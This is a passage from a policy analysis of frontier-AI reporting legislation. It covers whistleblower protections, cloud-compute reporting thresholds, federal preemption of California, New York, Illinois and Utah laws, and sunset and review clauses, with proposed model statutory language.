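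Employees are the most likely source of a first tip, because many people in a company know about a run that uses tens of thousands of chips. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain managers. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a worker shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.

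Lawmakers removed contractors from California's whistleblower protection, according to the analysis for the California Legislature, and an engineer who runs the training cluster may not count as a covered safety employee. Remedies are limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Illinois extended its general whistleblower law to good-faith reports of violations. The New York act has no whistleblower section.

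The FRONTIER Act does not protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Members of the public, including employees, may report a safety incident through the Under Secretary's confidential channel, but the Under Secretary is not required to read their reports, and a company could fire an employee for making one unless another law applied. A federal clause should protect everyone who works on training or security, including contractors, and entitle anyone fired for reporting to reinstatement and back pay.

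Congress could also pay whistleblowers for information. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives them between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. At the same rate, a whistleblower would receive $9 million to $27 million from a $90 million fine, enough to make up for a lost career. A whistleblower would receive nothing from a $900,000 registration fine, which is below the commission's minimum. Larger fines therefore also help officials detect violations. However, rewards may tempt employees to go to the government before telling their managers.

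Audits would catch some violations that no one reports. A large developer's yearly auditor can see all the records it reasonably needs, so with little extra work it could compare the company's log of chip use with its filings and list any unreported run above the threshold. The bill entitles the Attorney General, who has to prove any violation in court, only to a redacted copy of this audit. The Attorney General can demand the full text of the separate assessments of very large developers, and should be able to demand the full audit too.

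Cloud records are the best check on companies that rent their machines, because officials can use them to estimate which customers passed the threshold without filing a notice. About 96,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, would complete 10^26 operations in 30 days, and about 32,000 would do it in 90 days. Few customers rent on that scale, so officials would have few to contact.

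The same arithmetic exposes a flaw in the model clause on cluster reports, which requires operators to name customers that used more than one-tenth of a cluster's capacity in a quarter. That works for a cluster with a top speed of 10^20 operations per second, just large enough to be reportable. A customer using one-tenth of it at 40% efficiency would complete about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, well below the threshold. On a cluster ten times as fast, one-tenth of the capacity would yield 3 × 10^26. The customer could train a model with three times the threshold amount and never appear in a report. Adding a fixed amount would close the gap, and officials would also need a way to get the underlying records:

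> A report on a cluster shall also name each customer that, together with its affiliates, could have carried out more than 5 × 10^25 operations on the cluster during the quarter at the chips' theoretical maximum speed. The Under Secretary may subpoena any person for records of computing capacity sold, rented or used. A person may challenge the subpoena in court before complying. Developers and operators shall keep those records for five years.

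To hide a run of 10^26 operations in one quarter at 40% efficiency, a customer would now have to spread it over at least five clusters, which would slow the training. The right to challenge a subpoena is included because, in 2015, the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest records without first giving hotels a chance to object. The five-year period matches the general federal time limit for suing over civil penalties. That limit runs separately for each day of a continuing violation, so a company could not escape penalties by hiding a run until the limit for the first day had passed.

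According to the California Legislature's digest, SB 1047 would have required operators to adopt written procedures for any customer renting enough compute to train a covered model, and to assess what the customer planned to do with it. Operators can't reliably judge a customer's intentions, but they can count chips and hours, so a duty to report these numbers is easier to enforce. Network records may help officials tell training from answering users' questions, because training produces constant traffic between chips, but a customer could disguise the pattern.

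If a company owns its cluster, officials would have to combine chip-sales records with other evidence. Electricity use would show how hard the cluster was running, and the auditor's comparison or an employee's tip would show what it was used for.

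## Deciding what happens to state laws

State attorneys general can stand in for an inactive Justice Department only while they have a law to enforce. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a reporting law for developers of frontier models, and the main federal bills would override those laws in whole or in part. How Congress writes the override will determine whether the state laws could take over if the federal reporting duty fails.

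When federal law displaces state law, lawyers call it preemption. It takes several forms:

- A ceiling bars states from requiring anything stricter than, or different from, the federal duty.
- A floor leaves stricter state laws standing and displaces weaker ones.
- Conflict-only preemption displaces a state law only if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs the federal one.
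- A temporary freeze stops states from regulating a subject for a set number of years.
- Conditional displacement stops states from regulating a subject only while a federal rule on it is in force.

If a statute doesn't say which state laws it overrides, courts apply the conflict test, but they sometimes conclude that a detailed federal scheme leaves no room for state law. Drafters therefore usually state their choice in the text. Legal 500's *The FRESH Act Could Upend The Patchwork Of State PFAS Laws* (2026) describes a draft food-safety bill that sets a ceiling and would override any state requirement "not identical to" the federal one. The draft spares measures that a state's voters approved before September 1997, such as California's Proposition 65. Congress could similarly exempt AI laws passed before a set date.

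### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires every frontier developer to publish a report with each model release and to report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish a risk framework and send the office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

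New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to register with the state. Illinois's SB 315 also requires incident reports. It probably requires outside audits too, because neither California nor New York does, and *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, lists auditing among the standards that Congress would take over from the three states under the June draft of the federal bill.

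The FRONTIER Act would therefore replace duties much like its own. But California and New York do not require notice before a training run or reports on computing clusters, so their laws could not replace a federal duty to report compute. A state would have to pass a new law to do that.

### Attempts to override the states

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. In November, Trump called for "one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House leaders also considered adding a ban on state rules to the annual defense bill (Common Dreams 2025, *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*), but the bill's compromise text, released in early December, did not include the ban.

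Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to contest state AI laws. It also cut off part of the funding from a federal broadband program to states whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

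An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The task force must persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and no federal statute covers reports from AI developers. An argument that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce would have to overcome *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's limits on pork sales even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The threat of a suit may still influence legislators. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, a broader law than SB 53, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled.

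The Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement of July 2026 is an even weaker threat to reporting laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, the commission suggested that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Trump's order had asked the commission about laws that make developers alter a model's truthful output, and a duty to report stolen weights does not require developers to alter output. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

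The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while preserving state laws on their use or deployment. Trahan's office said that the three frontier laws would be "federalized" and that two other California laws, on training-data summaries and watermarks, would be preempted in whole or part. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between these two groups of laws. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could override all three frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not.

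On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in the FRONTIER Act, where Section 9(b) covers only disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June clause, endorsed the new bill, according to a Trahan press release carried by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigned against the freeze, complained that the override had no end date and would start immediately, while the federal system of outside assessors would take years to set up.

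Anthropic's draft bill would override state and local rules in the same three areas, according to Business Today, which relayed a report by Politico. In exchange, developers would publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Baker Botts describes the text as an early, private draft.

Trahan changed direction on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast reports that her new outline of the FRONTIER Act calls for "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal one.

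### One rulebook or many

The sponsors defended the July bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), made the same argument on behalf of technology companies at a panel in Washington on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said that companies wanted one standard they could follow in all 50 states, not preemption "for its own sake". As an example, he cited online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do it. He also said that small businesses bear the highest costs and may withdraw from states where compliance is too hard.

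CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast notes, and it covers state AI laws in general, of which 131 were enacted in 2025 alone. It is therefore poor evidence about three laws that require reports from a small number of very large developers.

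The industry has a better argument about incident reports. A company whose model weights had been stolen would have 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California, and would have to check whether each state's definition covered the theft. Each state office that received a report would also hold a description of the weakness the thieves had used. Congress could solve most of this by creating a single form and a single secure place to file it, without abolishing the states' power to require the report.

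Some opponents of preemption still want a federal role. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told the panel that states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He objected to a long freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, said that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts between state and federal law to ordinary conflict preemption.

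The 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that states had been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled.

At a discussion in May 2026, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a policy group, said that preempting state laws gets harder the longer Congress waits, because those laws differ (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026).

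### How far section 9 reaches

Section 9(b) of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, provides that no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three covered areas. The word "new" is ambiguous. If it means later than the Act, SB 53 and the other two laws would survive. If it means additional to the federal duties, a state could still enforce a duty identical to a federal one. The Supreme Court allowed roughly that for medical devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), under a clause that bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

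The sponsors seem to have intended something else, since the summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at all three state laws. Some judges give such summaries little weight. Congress could prevent years of litigation by adding a sentence that names the state laws the bill displaces or states that the bill displaces none.

The clause also covers many more companies than the rest of the bill. A "developer" for this purpose is any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no threshold for compute or revenue. Entities that only deploy models are excluded. A company that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations would have no federal duties, and no state could make it report a safety incident.

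The incident category covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not only catastrophes, so a hospital that built its own diagnostic model could claim that its state may not require it to report the model's errors. The state would reply that section 9 preserves laws on the use of AI. ARI warned of this risk to patients and consumers. The disclosure and audit categories are narrower because they depend on "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines in terms of frontier models.

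The FRONTIER Act would bar states from requiring disclosures about a model's "training" that relate to monitoring catastrophic risk. This would almost certainly block a state law requiring notice of large training runs. The Act does not require such notice itself, so there would be no state or federal requirement. States could probably still require reports on computing clusters, because those describe machines instead of a model.

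The bill's dates leave another gap. Suppose the president signed it on 1 March 2027 and courts accepted the sponsors' view of section 9. SB 53 would lose its force that day. The channel for federal incident reports would be due on 28 August 2027, and large developers would not owe a federal framework until 1 March 2028. In the meantime, California could not require incident reports or frameworks. The bill should displace state law on each subject only once companies must comply with the federal duty on that subject.

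### What remains if the federal duty fails

A preempted state law stays in the state's code, and it usually becomes enforceable again once Congress removes the federal law that displaced it. If a later Congress repealed the whole FRONTIER Act, SB 53 would probably revive, although by then California might have closed the office that received the reports.

The states are worse off if the federal law stays in force but does not work. Officials might never set up the incident channel, or might decline to sue anyone. Congress might repeal the reporting duties and leave section 9 in place. In each case the states still could not act, because the ban in section 9(b) does not depend on whether any federal duty is working.

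In *Napier v. Atlantic Coast Line* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law that required automatic doors on locomotive fireboxes and a Wisconsin law that required curtains to protect crews from the weather. A federal commission had the power to require both devices but had not done so. The Court ruled against the states anyway because Congress had given the commission authority over the whole subject, which left workers with no state or federal rule requiring either device.

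In the Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970, Congress instead allowed states to keep or adopt a safety rule until the Secretary of Transportation issues one covering the same subject. This is conditional displacement, and it would have preserved the state rules on curtains and firebox doors. But the federal rule displaces the state's as soon as it is issued, even if nobody enforces it, so Congress would need a better condition for displacing state laws on reporting by AI companies.

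A federal floor protects stricter state laws, but it can fail in the same way as a ceiling, because a strict federal duty that nobody enforces would still displace a weaker state one. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours for an incident report, while California's SB 53 allows 15 days. If the Under Secretary ignored late reports, a company could argue that it owed California nothing because the state's deadline was less protective. New York's 72-hour deadline might fall too, since it only equals the federal one. A floor should therefore preserve state laws that are "at least as protective", though that wording would still not preserve California's deadline.

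The three-year freeze's one advantage over the other bans is that it ends without a vote. A freeze enacted in March 2027 would last until March 2030. For most of the first two years, Trump's appointees would run the federal system with no state law as a backup. Companies would also have three years to persuade Congress to extend the freeze.

Conflict-only preemption gives the best protection because state laws stay in force, since a company can nearly always file both a state and a federal report. But the industry likes this form least, and a bill that needs Republican senators' votes and the president's signature may have to offer more. Jung argues that preemption requires bipartisan compromise, and a reporting law requires it too.

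A state law is a weaker backup to a federal law if it relies on federal definitions. New York copied definitions from the federal Corporate Transparency Act into its own law on company ownership. When the Treasury exempted American companies from federal reporting in 2025, the state law's coverage narrowed too. A state that wants its AI reporting law to serve as a backup should define a training run, a developer and an incident in its own statute.

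### Utah's HB 286 under each version

Fiefia's bill, Utah's HB 286, is a good test of these differences because it combined several kinds of duty. It would have covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. These larger developers would have had to publish a safety plan, and also a child protection plan if minors could foreseeably use their chatbot and it had a million monthly users. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued.

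A House committee in Utah approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast reports that Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to bring the bill back in the coming session, according to Keith.

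The table assumes that Utah passes the bill in 2027 and that each federal proposal is in effect.

| Federal approach | Safety plan | Incident report within 15 days | Child protection plan | Whistleblower suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Doubtful |
| Executive Order 14365 | Stands unless a court strikes it down | The same | The same | The same |
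| Three-year freeze, June 2026 | Probably blocked until it ends | Doubtful | Stands | Doubtful |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9(b) | Blocked | Blocked | Stands | Probably stands |
| Anthropic's draft | Blocked | Blocked | Probably stands | Probably stands |
| Trahan's floor | Gives way for most companies | Gives way | Stands | Stands if stronger than the federal protection |
| Conflict only | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |

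The June freeze is hard to apply because Utah's bill regulates both development and deployment. A plan for controlling a model's risks is at least partly about development, but an incident may happen months after release, when the draft would have let the state regulate. Section 9(b) is clearer because its list plainly covers the safety plan and the incident report. Unlike California, Utah could not argue that its law was older than the Act. The child protection plan survives because section 9(c) preserves laws that specifically protect minors. The whistleblower provision probably survives because the list covers reports "by a developer", and an employee's complaint is not one.

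Trahan's floor would preempt most of HB 286's core, because the federal deadline is shorter than Utah's and the federal framework comes with a yearly audit, which Utah's safety plan lacks. An exception is a company with $600 million in yearly revenue that has spent only $400 million on AI development over 36 months. That company would have to publish a plan in Utah but would fall below the federal spending threshold, so the state law is more protective in its case.

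None of these versions would have protected HB 286 from the pressure that stopped it in February. A federal floor preserves only the state laws that legislatures pass, and an administration that opposes the federal reporting duty can lobby against state laws too.

### Who decides that a state law is "more protective"

The July text does not name anyone to decide which state laws section 9 displaces, so the courts would decide. A developer could refuse to file in Utah and argue preemption when the state sued, or it could sue first and ask a federal judge to block the state law. Appeals from federal courts in Utah, California, New York and Illinois go to four different appeals courts, which could disagree for years.

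It is often unclear whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. A state law may cover more companies but give them more time to report. A law that requires a company to publish the details of a security failure informs the public but could help the next attacker, so the company would argue that it is less protective. A strong whistleblower clause might save Utah's longer deadline if a judge compared whole statutes, but not if the judge compared one duty at a time.

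Congress could let an agency decide what happens to state laws, which would be faster and more uniform, but a later administration could reverse the agency's position, as happened in trucking. Under a 1984 statute, the Secretary of Transportation decides whether a state's truck safety rule is stricter than the federal one and, if so, whether its benefit justifies the burden on commerce. In 2008 the department declined to review California's rules on meal and rest breaks for drivers because it considered them outside the statute. In 2018, under Trump, it reversed that view and overrode them, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2021. With the same power over AI laws, an administration that disliked reporting could remove the state duties while neglecting the federal one.

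Federal health privacy law offers a better model. It preserves state laws that are "more stringent", and the regulations list what makes them so, such as forbidding a disclosure that the federal rules allow. A list gives judges less room to disagree and gives no official a veto. Congress could go further and remove most of the need for comparison by letting one filing satisfy both laws:

> (a) A State may require a developer to report on any matter covered by this Act. (b) If this Act also requires the developer to report a fact, the developer satisfies the State requirement as to that fact by filing a complete and timely report of it under this Act, provided that the State may obtain a copy. (c) Otherwise the developer shall comply with the State requirement, including any duty to report additional facts or to report by an earlier date, unless doing so would make it impossible to comply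 with this Act. (d) In a dispute under this section, a court shall compare each requirement separately and shall not defer to a Federal agency's view.

Under this clause, the state duty matters most when the federal one fails. A company that files its federal reports on time has one main set of forms, as Schruers wants, but a company that skips them because nobody in Washington is checking has no defense if California enforces its law. If Congress repeals the federal duty, no federal filing is possible and the state laws apply in full. No official has to certify that the federal system has broken down.

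Utah's 15-day deadline would also survive, because a federal report filed within 72 hours would satisfy it. Subsection (a) would let a state require its own notice of training runs, which section 9(b) would probably forbid.

The industry's objection would be to subsection (c), which lets 50 states add questions and shorten deadlines. If the sponsors need a ceiling to win enough votes, they can keep section 9(b) and add conditions:

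> Section 9(b) applies to a subject only from the date developers must first comply with the corresponding duty in this Act. It does not protect a developer that has failed to file a report due under this Act. It does not apply while the Under Secretary is not accepting the report, or after the Government has waived the duty or announced that it will not enforce the duty.

The last condition addresses announcements like the one the Treasury made about company-ownership reports in 2025. The sentence about developers that fail to file covers cases where federal officials neglect enforcement without announcing it, because a state could sue any company that had not filed, whether or not officials had made an announcement. The drawback of this version is that states could not require anything Congress had left out, so the federal statute would have to include the notice of training runs from the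 start.

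## Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause ends a law, or one power in it, on a set date unless Congress renews it. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the law at intervals but leaves it in force. Some members of Congress may demand a sunset clause in return for their votes, so sponsors should know what they would be giving up by agreeing to one.

### The case against entrenching an early law

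The first AI reporting law will probably contain a mistake. In January 2022 a drafter might well have measured language models by their number of parameters, the figure that companies then advertised. A threshold of 100 billion would have covered Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that the Google laboratory DeepMind had just announced. Two months later DeepMind presented Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on far more text with about the same compute. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on most tests, yet the law would not have covered it. Compute is a better measure, but distillation and reasoning models have already made it less reliable.

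A mistake like this is hard to undo, because the voting rules that make a statute hard to repeal also make it hard to correct. Some people will also come to depend on the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, verification organizations would earn money from assessments that the law requires, and the largest developers might come to like rules that burden new rivals more than themselves. A small company that wanted Congress to abolish a useless report would have to get the attention of both houses and the president. With an end date, supporters would instead have to make the case for renewal, and by then they should have several years of reports as evidence.

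An end date can also win votes from members who would accept a five-year trial but not a permanent program, and it gives reformers leverage. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which expired on 12 June 2026, lets spy agencies collect foreigners' messages without a warrant, along with messages from Americans who write to them. *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026), written for a site that campaigns for privacy, reports that supporters want to renew it before January. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that a Democratic Congress would pass "a very different 702". Opponents want agents to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages, and they would have had little chance of a vote without an end date.

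These arguments apply best to provisions that restrict companies or cost them a lot. They are much weaker for a requirement to file a short notice of training runs, which costs little to keep even if it proves useless. If a useful notice requirement expires, the government stops learning about new runs, and no official has to defend ending it.

### The chemical-plant program

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program (CFATS) resembled a compute reporting law in that companies told the Department of Homeland Security which dangerous chemicals they held, and officials decided which sites needed attention. HS Today's *CFATS Expiration* describes the program as a response to the attacks of September 2001 and puts the number of listed chemicals at more than 300. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, screened more than 40,000 sites and classed 3,200 as high-risk, and those sites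 had to have security plans.

The program's authority ran out in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years. On 26 July an objection in the Senate blocked a motion to take up the House bill, and the senators soon left for recess, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, made the objection. From 28 July, CISA could not require companies to report their chemicals, inspect their sites or hold them to their security plans, according to the agency's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. The program's regulations were still on the books, but no statute authorized them.

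Four months later Kelly Murray, who ran the program, estimated the effects. Murray (2023), in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, gave these figures:

- CISA had been inspecting about 160 sites a month, and more than a third of the inspections had found security gaps.
- It had been checking about 9,000 names a month against the government's terrorist watchlist, so companies had since had to decide on access for about 36,000 people without a check.
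- At least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals without the government knowing where they were.

Murray was asking Congress to restore the program, so she had reason to stress the harm. HS Today gives slightly different estimates: 180 sites and 41,000 people. Murray also thought CISA would probably have identified a known or suspected terrorist in those four months. That is doubtful, because by her own count the checks had found only "more than 10" people with possible terrorist ties since they began. The loss of the site reports is easier to believe, since CISA had no other complete source.

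The program was still lapsed in November 2026, largely because of one senator's objection, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. At the old rates, CISA would have carried out about 6,400 inspections and checked 360,000 names in those 40 months. Companies can still request a voluntary visit, but CISA cannot make them fix the problems it finds.

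CFATS ended despite almost unanimous support in the House, because renewal also required the Senate to act and opponents could block it by delaying. Congress could not have protected the program with a clause that renewed it whenever one house voted for renewal, because under *INS v. Chadha* one house acting alone cannot change people's legal duties.

### Three extensions of the cyber law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyberattacks with the government or each other. It gives them protection from lawsuits, an exemption from antitrust law, and confidential treatment of what they share. Congress limited the law to ten years so that it could revisit and revise it, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). The law expired on 30 September 2025, and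 a government shutdown began the next day.

| Act of Congress | New end date | Gap before it |
|---|---|---|
| Original law, December 2015 | 30 September 2025 | None |
| Stopgap spending law, November 2025 | 30 January 2026 | About six weeks |
| Spending law signed on 3 February 2026 | 30 September 2026 | A few days |
| Stopgap spending law signed on 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 | None |

Congress has not revised the law in any of these extensions. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the February act changed only the end date. Paul, who now chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has held up a long renewal because he wants to address free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US cyber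 intel sharing law set for temporary extension* (2025) reported that Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of the software company Exabeam, called the lapse "the moment to rethink" the law and wanted a leaner successor.

The end date has produced one serious attempt at revision. Section 1706 of the annual defense bill that the House passed would extend the cyber law through 2035, add a definition of AI and update its sharing procedures. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations support the section. But in July the Senate failed to open debate on its own version of the bill, by 50 votes to 46, and members are still arguing over money for the war with Iran. Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026) reports that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John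 Thune, began moving a package that would fund the government and might include the defense bill. If nothing passes by 11 December, the cyber law will lapse for a third time because of unrelated disputes.

The lapses seem to have done little damage so far. Computer Weekly judged that the first one had a limited effect on sharing, and nobody appears to have published a count of the reports lost. The gaps were short, and the law continues to protect information that companies shared before it expired. According to Brown (2026), *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, Congress also made the February renewal retroactive to the original end date, so it covered what companies had shared in between.

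Congress would find a gap in a reporting duty harder to repair than a gap in legal protection. It can restore a company's protection for the past, but courts are unlikely to uphold a fine for not filing a report that no law required at the time. A renewed law could require late reports on runs from the gap, if companies had kept the records. Because companies would know the law's expiration date years ahead, they could also schedule runs they wanted to hide for the gap.

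Other programs may come to rely on a law with an end date. The Treasury Department has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, through which companies and agencies find and fix software vulnerabilities. Industry groups warned House leaders in July that Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 law's protections, Federal News Network reported. Similarly, if CAISI planned its tests of new models around training-run notices, a lapse in the reporting law could disrupt them.

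### Who gains when Congress does nothing

Each of the two lapsed laws had an end date that covered the whole law. Congress could choose other designs, and the most important difference between them is what happens if Congress fails to vote.

| Design | If Congress does nothing | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-law sunset | Every duty ends | Companies that would rather not report, and any senator willing to delay a renewal |
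| Sunset of one power | That power ends and the rest of the law continues | Companies subject to the power |
| Sunset of preemption only | State laws apply again and the federal duties continue | States, and supporters of stricter rules |
| Review with a report to Congress | The law continues unchanged | Supporters of the law |
| Expiry only if Congress votes for it | The law continues unchanged | Supporters of the law, although opponents can get a vote |

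Putting a sunset on a single power makes sense when officials could do serious harm by misusing it. Congress can soften the effect by letting actions already under way finish. Macon reports that spy agencies still collect messages under section 702 because a special court approved the current program before the statute lapsed. That approval seems to last until March 2027. But letting actions continue also reduces the pressure on members of Congress to settle the matter, as the past six months suggest.

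If preemption of state laws expires on a set date, companies that want one national rulebook would have to ask Congress to renew it, and members could demand evidence that the companies had filed their reports. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act took this approach with its three-year freeze on state laws. Its drafters were willing to use longer terms elsewhere, since the same draft would have extended the cyber law through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

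A review clause that requires a report to Congress leaves the reporting duty in force, but members can ignore the report. Opponents of entrenchment would object that an outdated law can then survive through neglect. Congress can answer part of that objection by letting members force a vote. The 1994 law that approved US membership of the World Trade Organization required the US Trade Representative to report on the membership every five years, and then let members of Congress force a vote on withdrawal. The House rejected withdrawal by 363 votes to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005.

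A guaranteed vote could make a reporting law much easier to repeal. These procedures usually limit debate in the Senate, so opponents would need only a simple majority there, rather than 60 votes, and the president's signature. Republicans could have repealed such a law on their own in 2025. A sponsor who has to offer a guaranteed vote could limit it to the House.

### Reviews in the FRONTIER Act

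The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives has no sunset. The reporting duties, the emergency powers and the override of state laws would all continue until Congress repealed them. The bill does require several reviews besides the one of the thresholds every two years:

- The Under Secretary must review the rules on frontier AI frameworks at least once a year and update them where necessary.
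- Each large developer must review its own framework every year. If it makes a significant change, it has 30 days to publish its reasons.
- The Under Secretary must send Congress and the president a yearly report on safety incidents, starting by 1 January 2028.
- The GAO's yearly report on the verification organizations must also judge how independent they are from the AI industry.
- The Secretary of Commerce must report twice a year on emergency orders, and must send Congress a copy of each order within three days.

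The bill does not require anyone to examine whether companies file the required reports, whether officials use them, or whether the law is worth its cost. The yearly incident report would not show this, because it gives only anonymized totals and leaves out anything that could reveal a trade secret or a security weakness. If it listed no incidents, Congress could not tell whether there had been none or whether companies had failed to report them. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the first report would cover only about the first four months after the incident channel was due to open.

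Individual emergency orders expire under the bill. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it with a new finding based on current facts. If officials do nothing, the company gets its model back. That is a reasonable default for an order that can shut down a business, but a poor one for a routine filing requirement.

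### A review clause that keeps reporting in force

Congress could add a review of the whole Act without putting the duties at risk:

> (a) Not later than March 1, 2029, and every 2 years thereafter, the Comptroller General shall publish a report on the operation of this Act. (b) The report shall answer these questions: (1) How many filings were due under each section, and how many arrived on time? (2) Which training runs or computing clusters above the threshold went unreported? (3) What decisions did Federal officials base on the filings? (4) What did each duty cost developers and operators? (5) Which duties should Congress add, change or repeal? (c) The Comptroller General may inspect and copy any filing under this Act. The Under Secretary, and each person that owes a filing, shall provide other records for the report within 30 days after the Comptroller General requests them. (d) The Comptroller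 General shall put confidential information in a separate annex for Congress. (e) Not later than 90 days after publication, the Under Secretary shall publish a response to each recommendation. (f) Each duty in this Act remains in effect until repealed by law. A late, missing or unfavorable report does not suspend or end a duty.

Subsection (a) assigns the review to the Comptroller General, the head of the GAO, whom the president nominates for a single 15-year term and cannot fire. *Bowsher v. Synar* does not prevent this, because the review only informs Congress. The review dates fall about two months after each new Congress begins, so members would have nearly two years to act on each report. If the Act took effect in March 2027 with the model clause on training runs, the first review could draw on seven quarters of cluster reports.

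The GAO could answer question (2) in subsection (b) by comparing the cluster reports with the developers' notices. Question (3) tests the complaint that agencies collect reports and never read them. If officials could not name a decision that depended on the notices, Congress would have a good reason to drop them. Question (4) covers actual costs because BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year was only a forecast.

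Subsection (c) settles in advance the kind of dispute over records that the GAO has had before. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its lawsuit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. Congress made clear in 2017 that the GAO can sue for agency records, but a company could still refuse to cooperate unless the statute required it to. Without the default in subsection (f), a company might argue that its duty to report depended on a review that never took place.

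If the sponsors need an end date to win votes, they should attach it to the emergency powers and the override of state laws, and leave the reports alone:

> Sections 8 and 9(b) expire on June 30, 2031. An emergency order in effect on that date continues until it would otherwise lapse. No other provision of this Act expires.

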